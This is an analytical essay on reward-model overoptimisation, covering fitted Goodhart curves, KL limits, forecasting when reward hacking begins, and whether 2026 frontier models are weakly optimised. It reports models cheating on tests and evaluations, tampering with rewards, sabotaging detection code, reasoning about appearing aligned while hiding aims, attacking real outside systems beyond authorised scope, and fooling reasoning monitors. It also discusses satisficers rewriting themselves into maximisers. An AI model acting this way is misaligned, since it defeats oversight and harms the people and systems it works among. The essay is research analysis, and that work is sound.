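A curve of this kind takes many measurements, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

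The true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, in nats, these curves fitted best:

best-of-N: true score = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β·log d)

The starting model scores zero. The constants α and β differ between proxies. Roughly, α reflects the gain from early optimisation, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain.

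The curves imply that overshooting is much easier in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N peaks at d = α/2β and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses its whole gain at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the curve holds that far, training for 2.7 times as long as the ideal would erase the whole gain.

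Larger reward models had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for other sizes. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. In this setting, a KL limit that suited best-of-N would therefore have been cautious for reinforcement learning, but using reinforcement learning's limit for best-of-N would have allowed too much optimisation. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

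The main weakness is that the "true" scorer was itself a large model. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, best-of-N chose "A sponge", which had a true score of 0.48. With N between 100 and 1,000, it chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With N = 30,000, it chose a pothole, which the large model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and scores on a single question can rise and fall like this. The experiment also can't capture the large model's errors in predicting human judgements. If the small models learned those errors too, the turning point probably appeared later than it would have with human judges.

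### How much pressure can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in September 2026. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, then either kept the best of N or reweighted the answers as a Boltzmann optimiser would.

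Their theory assumes that the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that each answer has a chance p of being relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The K term is the usual limit on what selection can achieve. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The system has no data on any others, so it can't do better than choosing the best of these relevant answers. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound.

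Pressure beyond about log(pM) nats therefore gains nothing, and ten times as much data allows at most about 2.3 more nats of useful pressure. The maximum benefit also grows very slowly with more data. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

The experimental results were consistent with this slow growth. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, while a straight line in M explained 57%. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the √(log M) curve still explained about 95%. But a curve based on log M fit just as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

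This law is of limited use for finding the turning point. The researchers fitted the height of the peak, not its location, and they found each peak by checking every value of N against the true scorer. The theory doesn't predict a decline either, because the proxy in its proof equals the expected true quality given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers average true quality. The formula therefore describes where extra pressure stops helping, while the point at which it starts to hurt depends on how far a trained reward model falls short of that ideal proxy.

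### Other ways of learning from preferences

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the language model directly on human comparisons. In their survey, Wang and colleagues report that Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar declines with DPO and related methods at higher KL budgets, even before the model had completed one pass through the data. Wang and colleagues add that the model can end up concentrating on a narrow set of safe but not very useful answers.

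A more accurate reward model may help less than its accuracy suggests. Wang and colleagues found that reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer did consistently better on validation tests than those that don't, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when a language model was trained against them. Gao and colleagues had earlier found some weak evidence to the contrary, that reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation. The newer result is a reason not to rely on validation accuracy alone when setting a limit on optimisation pressure.

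Developers can also collect fresh human judgements and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. If the total distance d is split over k rounds, the reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues implies an extra gain of

β · d · log k.

Moving from one round to two adds 0.69·β·d, while moving from ten to eleven adds only about 0.10·β·d. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which becomes less plausible as the rounds get shorter. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found the same general pattern: repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, but each further round gained less.

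### Why true reward turns, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the fall geometrically. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, the best policy for the proxy diverges from the best policy for the true reward once optimisation pushes the agent against a boundary of what is possible, where the two rewards disagree.

Suppose an assistant has 12 hours. People want reports, but the proxy counts finished reports and answered messages equally. A report takes three hours and a message takes one. If training follows the steepest increase in the score, it raises both numbers equally until the assistant produces three of each, which uses all 12 hours. After that, training can raise the score only by replacing reports with messages, at three messages per report, until the assistant produces 12 messages and no reports. The score rises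 from 0 to 6 to 12, while the number of reports rises from 0 to 3 and then falls back to 0.

This picture leads to a stopping rule. Each reward can be treated as a direction, and each training step as a movement. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward points within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is certain to raise true reward only if

φ + θ < 90°.

In the example, the true reward is at 45° to the proxy. The early steps follow the proxy exactly, so their angle to it, φ, is zero and they are safe. Steps along the boundary are at 63° to the proxy. Adding the 45° gives 108°, so the developer should stop at the boundary. That is the best point on the path, though the assistant could have written four reports by ignoring messages.

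The rule requires a trustworthy bound on θ, but not exact knowledge of the true reward. Finding that bound takes some independent information about what people want, just as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty requires an estimate of the correlation. A loose bound is safe but may stop training long before further training would do any harm.

### Tests with an exact answer

Tests are cleaner on tasks where a program can compute the true score exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter to each decision. The true score is high when the explanation cites the features that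 matter and leaves out the rest.

The researchers then replaced this score with flawed versions and trained the model for 150 steps against each. Before training, they measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half a mistake. The model's true score started at 0.73. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two training runs.

| Checker | What is wrong with it | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
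| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Nothing | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Coarse | Confuses similar features | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 13% | 0.69 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |

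The sufficiency checker produced the clearest reward hacking. Citing every feature is always enough to determine the decision, so the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first run, the checker's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67.

The outcome-only checker was the least accurate, yet it did slightly less damage. The model already got nearly every decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps its attempts all earned the same reward and it learned nothing. A very poor proxy can do little harm because it exerts little pressure, but this restraint isn't dependable. In one run of a later replication, the same checker lowered the model's true score about as much as the sufficiency checker did.

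Training can also do damage that ordinary tests miss. The padded model had the highest overall score of any version on real access policies it had not seen. Relevant features made up a larger share of all the features in those policies, so citing nearly everything raised its score.

Random mistakes are less harmful when they affect fewer scores. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that a model of about a billion parameters, trained on school mathematics, did no measurably worse when 10% of the checker's verdicts were flipped. The noisy checker in the access-rule experiment had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, so it misread at least one in about 80% of the explanations it scored.

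The mathematics experiment also included a checker that scored only the format of an answer. The model learned to use the right format 97% of the time. Its accuracy reached 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other, compared with 44.4% after training with a correct checker and 18.3% for prompting with three worked examples. Training on format alone missed most of the possible gain, but after 80 steps it had not made the model worse. When an experiment finds no decline, it may have stopped too soon, or the proxy's errors may waste effort without doing harm.

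### Do more capable systems turn sooner?

Gradual decline at least gives developers a chance to notice it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied agents in varied environments and, according to Gao and colleagues, found phase transitions, or abrupt changes, in some of them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that stronger optimisation and more capable models can widen the gap between proxy and intended reward. Abrupt changes are a serious problem for the restraint claim because a developer could see true performance improve at every capability level tested and still get a bad result at the next one.

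Greater capability does not make overoptimisation worse in every experiment. Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model began with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was about the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence of a general rule.

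Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the access-rule experiment with another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. When the model began with a true score of 0.67, training against the sufficiency checker left its true score only 0.017 lower than training on the exact score did. After more initial training had raised its starting score to 0.76, the gap was 0.087. The weaker version was apparently not competent enough to exploit the checker's flaw. A proxy that looks safe with today's model may therefore stop being safe with a better one, even if nobody changes the proxy or trains against it for longer.

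### Search at run time

For methods that search at run time, such as best-of-N, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as optimisation pressure rises: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

If the curve has a single peak and the measurements are accurate, a developer can find the best of 1,000 settings in about 15 measurements, using a standard search method that discards part of the range after each one. Some of those measurements will be past the peak, which is fine for answers that a person can read and throw away, but not for actions in the world. If the true curve falls before it rises, a developer who stops at the first sign of decline will miss the gains.

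Changing how the search treats unusual answers may move the turning point. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), results from ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse as N grew. When the researchers subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the score of any answer unlike those the reward model was trained on, results kept improving with larger N in their tests. This only shows that the turning point was not within the range of N they tried.

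Robots are a harder case because an overrated choice can break a safety rule. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests on models that turn images and instructions into movements. As the number of candidates, N, grew, the selection increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too high. With N = 75, choosing at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates, worked modestly better than always taking the top one. No single degree of randomness was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, so choosing a good setting required some knowledge of the errors.

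### Can anyone locate the turning point beforehand?

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can, since nobody can write down the true goal. The fitted curves show this is too pessimistic within a single setting. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N curve after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000 well. They did this without a formula for the goal, using only a scorer they could consult.

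But the extrapolation was shorter than it sounds, because going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 only raises the divergence from 5.9 nats to 10, and d, the quantity in the formula, from 2.4 to 3.2. The task and the true scorer also stayed the same. A developer setting a limit for a new system needs a prediction that holds under much larger changes.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast the first training step at which a model trained on coding problems would exploit loopholes in its tests in at least half of its attempts. How often the model did this before training was a poor predictor, so they built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, cheat on or fail each problem. The simulator learns from real training runs how each batch of attempts changes those chances.

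The researchers fitted their forecasting method to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset of detected cheating in a model with 4 billion under eight new training schedules. Its median error was 11%, compared with 24% for a forecast based on five real runs of the schedule being predicted. It also helped them choose an order of problems that let training continue for almost twice as long before onset. This is a strong result because the method transfers across model size and training settings. But the new schedules used the same pool of problems, the researchers already knew the loopholes, and the method predicted detected cheating, not a fall in true performance.

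Monitoring during training can give a shorter warning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) computed a warning score from saved copies of a model. For copies that cheated in fewer than 5% of attempts but had a high score, the cheating rate 20 training steps later was 37%. For copies that already cheated in 15–30% of attempts but had a low score, it was 25%. Depending on its level, the score indicated sustained cheating within about 20 or 40 steps. That might be enough warning to stop a run, but it comes too late to help decide whether to start one.

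Arunkumar and colleagues' test before training could identify a dangerous checker, but it could not reliably predict how much damage the checker would do. In their first set of runs, damage was roughly proportional to how often the checker preferred the worse explanation, multiplied by the share of training steps from which the model learned anything. Checkers that overrated explanations did more than twice as much damage per mistake as checkers that underrated them. When the researchers rebuilt the experiment with different software, this difference remained, and the sufficiency checker did some damage in all ten runs. But the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, against about 0.22 in the original, and the fitted constants were three to four times smaller. The size of the trained component, numerical precision and longer training did not explain the change.

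The type of error matters too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers deliberately added different biases to a scorer, and the onset of reward hacking varied substantially with the bias. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* sets out conditions under which the information available in training is not enough to distinguish correct answers from hacked ones. Under those conditions, no forecast based only on that information can work, however good the simulator is.

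Even with perfect measurements, results at low pressure may give no sign that true value will later fall. With the earlier proxy that badly overrates one option in 1,000, keeping the top 10% by score applies 2.3 nats of pressure, and average true value is then within about 1% of what a perfect proxy would achieve. Any smooth curve fitted up to that point would predict further improvement, but average true value starts to fall at about 4.8 nats, and by 6.9 nats the whole gain is gone.

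Maier and colleagues are therefore wrong that prediction always requires a formal description of the goal, but nobody has yet shown that prediction works for an unfamiliar task and an unfamiliar kind of error. To test this, researchers could fit a forecasting method at low pressure on several tasks with exact true scores. Before raising the pressure on a new task whose proxy fails in a different way, they would publish a predicted turning point with a margin of error. They would then raise the pressure, preferably through reinforcement learning, to at least two or three times the largest d used in the fitting. The method should also beat a simple guess, such as the average turning point on the earlier tasks.

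Repeating this test would also help developers decide how early to stop optimising. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but developers can't tell how wide to make it without knowing roughly where the turning point is. If forecasts for new tasks often put the turning point at three times the pressure at which it actually occurs, a developer would have to stop at a third of the predicted pressure or less, and then check whether the system was still useful.

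## Are today's frontier models weakly optimised?

Forecasts of the turning point would matter most for frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, but nobody seems to have published one for them. Nobody seems to have published the KL divergence between any frontier model of 2026 and the pretrained network it started as, either. Anyone checking whether these models satisfy the restraint claim therefore has to rely on studies of smaller models and on how frontier models behave when cheating would earn a higher score.

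### Reasons to think the pressure is light

Language models get most of their knowledge, including their concepts of honesty and harm, from pretraining. Pretraining does not reward a model for finding whatever scores highest under its concept of honesty, so it does not train the model to exploit errors in that concept.

Reinforcement learning can create such a reason, but it may mostly teach a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested open models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more of the problems when given many attempts. Training had apparently made the models produce some existing solutions more often and lose some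 of the rarer ones.

Success rates give a rough idea of how much optimisation pressure training applies. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and the trained model always solves it, the trained model's divergence from the base model on that problem is at least 4.6 nats, which is the divergence of a quantilizer that keeps the top 1%. The true figure may be higher, since training also changes the length and style of answers.

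*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a reason why reinforcement learning might keep a model close to the base model. Many different models can perform a new task equally well. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, so it tends to reach a solution with a small KL divergence from the base model, whereas training on fixed examples can end much further away.

Ordinary use probably adds little pressure. Correcting a letter, for example, presents no obstacle that the model could overcome by doing harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar point about four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that had internet access by mistake. It considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from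 tests and training, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million.

But an average over so many transcripts doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in the few situations that prompt it. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed such behaviour about 30% of the time.

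### Longer tasks and more training

The studies of distance from the base model used fairly small models and short problems. Frontier models now work as agents for hours, and each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. If a trained agent differs from its base model by 0.001 nats per token, the difference over 100,000 tokens is 100 nats. That is enough for the agent to always take a course of action that the base model would take once in 10^43 attempts. Cohen and colleagues gave this reason for measuring divergence over a whole episode.

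Longer training may also take models beyond what the base model can do. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved some problems the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. They used a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, but periodically reset the reference to a more recent copy of the model being trained. The penalty therefore limited how far the model moved between resets, but not how far it moved from the base model overall.

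Developers have greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning they do. OpenAI said in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) that it had scaled up training compute by another factor of ten to develop o3. A few months later, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Neither company said how far the training moved the model from its base, and compute is a poor measure of that distance. The extra compute might go into harder problems or longer attempts, and a strong KL penalty can keep a model close to its base however long training lasts.

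The quality of the targets has also been hard to maintain. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments (tasks together with the program or model that scores them) faster than it could vet them. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from rewards a model could cheat to tasks that did not work. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs, but says that some flawed ones still get through.

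### A model that cheats on its tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and saw how much cheating can affect a measurement (METR, 2026). It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

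| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as success measures the proxy, the score that the tests award. Counting it as failure comes closer to what the testers wanted to know but may be too strict, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

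The result shows that the model exploits errors in a proxy when it finds them. It doesn't show that training has passed the turning point. That would require the model's honest performance to fall as training continues, a trend that can't be seen by testing a single model. A model can become more useful on average while its rare failures become more common, as happened at the railway junction.

Cheating is not clear evidence of unusually intense training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in gridworlds, simple simulated environments originally designed for other kinds of agent. It concluded that reward hacking follows from optimising a proxy with a capable model, rather than from particular training choices. If so, a capable model may find the flaw in a score after only moderate training.

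### Can cheating spread to other behaviour?

It matters a great deal for the weak-optimisation assumption whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests otherwise keeps its values. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments where this cheating was possible.

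The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses involved reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

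Preventing the cheating stopped the misalignment from spreading, and more varied safety training also helped. The researchers also tried "inoculation prompting", adding a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

This makes it hard to predict damage to a model's values from optimisation pressure alone. The model learned to exploit the same flawed scores almost perfectly with and without the extra line, yet the rest of its behaviour changed in very different ways. A plausible explanation is that a model learns that it is the kind of system that breaks rules when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. A KL limit would distinguish between the two cases only if the models happened to end up at different distances from the base model.

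The researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often such a spread happens in normal training. In a later experiment that was closer to normal training, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model, one of its larger ones, on 80 real environments where models had cheated during earlier training or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. It was also willing to give dangerous weapons advice to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less.

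Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to do harm over many steps to complete a task. The experiment supports that, but the trained model had both more reinforcement learning and worse targets than the earlier version it was compared with. An equal amount of training on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the two effects. The public models are only a rough substitute for that control, since their training also differed in other ways.

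### What were the models after?

In August 2026 METR reported on a test in which OpenAI agents had attacked an outside company. METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test scored them. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The attack resembles a pattern that Wang and colleagues describe in their survey. They sort reward hacking into four levels: exaggerating surface features that please a scorer, such as length; producing reasoning that only looks sound; exploiting the scorer's biases; and tampering with the tests and tools people use to observe the model's work. They suggest that a model that practises these shortcuts can learn to treat the scorer as separate from the task, and then look for whichever is easier to satisfy. An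 agent that goes to great lengths to understand its scorer has apparently learned to make that distinction.

The Claude incidents look different. Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercise they had been set, had no detectable goals beyond it, and did not try to hide what they had done. The problem was that they kept going. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

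The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding work. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore judge the situation fairly well when it had no task to finish, but did worse when the correct answer would have required it to stop. Of the four claims, this is mainly a failure of use, because the model had the relevant understanding but did not act on it.

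Other models responded better. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified a company as real but attacked it on the assumption that it was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue after the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic looked for the origin of this biased reasoning and did not find a single cause. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and the problem has generally decreased in newer models. That counts against the idea that each extra step of optimisation makes a model's judgement worse. But some of the damage may have happened early, or more training against flawed scores and better alignment training may have had opposing effects.

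### Who measured the risk?

Anthropic nevertheless rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) gave this rating in August, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated it in September. The rating was previously "very low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 records the change.

The rating rests on Anthropic's arguments that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that it would probably have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. Anthropic also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the remaining harm. The rating therefore doesn't measure how strongly the models are optimised or how accurate their values are. A model with badly flawed targets could still earn a low rating because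 it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe or because people would stop it. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Outsiders have checked parts of this. The Opus 5.5 system card mentions external testing that supported Anthropic's conclusions, but that testing concerned the model's ability to automate AI research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment estimate on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

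METR had much better access when it examined a different risk, because Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The estimate that matters more for weak optimisation has therefore had a less thorough outside review.

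Tests of a model's behaviour can miss misalignment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, warned that a model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment, and noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic's pre-release tests also did not reveal the misalignment in the later incidents. The company tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

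Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 has the best score so far on the company's automated behavioural audit and is much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it is given. This may well be a real improvement, but the audit is a proxy, and developers who keep changing their training until the audit improves are optimising against it, even if no model trains on the audit score. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could have detected something worse. It said it might become more worried about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

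### Flawed scores or flawed values?

One reading of this record is that strong optimisation has begun to expose errors in imperfect targets, as the theory predicts, and that learned human values will fail in the same way. Another is that the targets that failed were scores for tasks such as passing a test or completing a security exercise. Nobody thought those scores captured what people value, so their failure is weak evidence of how an accurate concept of honesty or harm would fare under strong optimisation.

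Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the task-score reading. A program that checks an answer does not check how the model obtained it, so a model that cheats has not misunderstood honesty. Inoculation prompting and the effect of authorisation on Opus 4.7 also suggest that a model's behaviour depends heavily on what it thinks it is allowed to do.

But models have also exploited targets meant to capture human values. Anthropic says that in February 2026 it undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. Among other things, the model had been gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The gridworld study gives the sycophancy of OpenAI's chat models as another example. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably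 contributed. These rewards were proxies for honesty and for what users want, but both failures involved a separate scorer, so they do not show whether the concepts the models learned in pretraining were wrong.

The task-score reading is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the same model holds the values and pursues the scores. Suppose a pretrained model faces a task that it can't complete honestly. It cheats once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise admits defeat. The trained model can be treated as a Boltzmann optimiser with two targets. Its concept of honesty, which is entirely correct, counts against cheating with a weight of 5, and the task score counts in favour with a weight that grows during training. When the score's weight is zero, the model cheats about once in 148,000 attempts. It cheats 13% of the time when that weight is 10, and 52% of the time when it is 12. The concept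 of honesty is the same in all three cases, and pursuing it more weakly would not have reduced the cheating.

The restraint claim therefore looks doubtful when frontier models work on tasks with checkable scores, but still plausible for most ordinary conversations. Researchers don't know whether it holds for the human concepts themselves, because they have hardly tested those concepts as targets under strong optimisation pressure in models this large.

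Further experiments would help to decide between the readings. The simplest is the control missing from Anthropic's experiment, which would train a model equally hard on repaired environments. If that model stays well behaved, the flawed scores caused the recklessness. If it also becomes reckless, better scores will not be enough. Researchers could also train a frontier model against a scorer for honesty alone, with no task to complete, and have people who never see the scores judge the honesty of its answers as optimisation pressure rises. A decline in honesty would be direct evidence that proxies for human values fail as task scores do. To find out whether the scorer or the model's own concept of honesty was at fault, the researchers would need to use that concept as the scorer.

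Developers could run another test on the copies of a model they already save during training. For each copy, they could ask the model in isolation whether an action would be harmful, then see whether it takes that action when a task rewards it. If its judgement stays accurate while its behaviour gets worse, the model still has the concept but acts on it less, as seems to have happened with Mythos 5. If its judgement gets worse too, training has damaged the concept itself. Reporting the total KL divergence from the pretrained model alongside these results, separately for agentic tasks and ordinary conversations, would show how much optimisation pressure each change took.

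## Would a limit on optimisation last?

Suppose those tests went well, and a developer had a useful system that was safe because it optimised weakly. The restraint claim would be true on the day of testing, but the system or its developer might later remove the limit.

### Why a modest agent might become a maximiser

A satisficer is an agent that stops once its result is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines one that values paperclips and aims for an expected total of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has met that target, so it has no reason to turn the rest of the world into paperclips.

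Armstrong argues that it also has no reason to avoid becoming an agent that would. If U is the satisficer's utility and E stands for expected value, then

E(U, if some agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if that agent satisfices U),

because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. (The exception is a world where others punish maximisers.) Any target that the satisficer can reach with some plan, it can therefore also reach by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to that. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier route. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to rule out every variant of this move.

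The essay's title overstates its argument. A satisficer is indifferent between all the actions that meet its target, so it need not prefer to become a maximiser. But a reader gave an example in which it would have to. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or decline them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would decline them and get ten, which raises her expectation to nine, so she can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser.

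Another reader replied that Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance instead of judging each move separately. She would then decide before the toss to decline the nine, and would not have to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. That is true in this example, but only because Sally's target is the most she can expect to get. If her target were 8.5, either strategy would meet it. The pressure to become a maximiser is therefore strongest when the target is close to the best achievable result, which is a reason not to give a satisficer very ambitious goals.

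An agent with an easy target could do almost anything, and in 2015 Armstrong decided that this was the more serious problem. If pressing a button meets the target, the agent can press it and stop. It can also turn itself into a maximiser of nearly anything, as long as the new agent still presses the button. The outcome then depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable actions. A quantilizer will rewrite itself at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution would. One commenter on Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) claimed that quantilizers can also be stable under reflection, meaning that they would not choose to drop their own limits, but offered no proof and referred to work that was not yet public.

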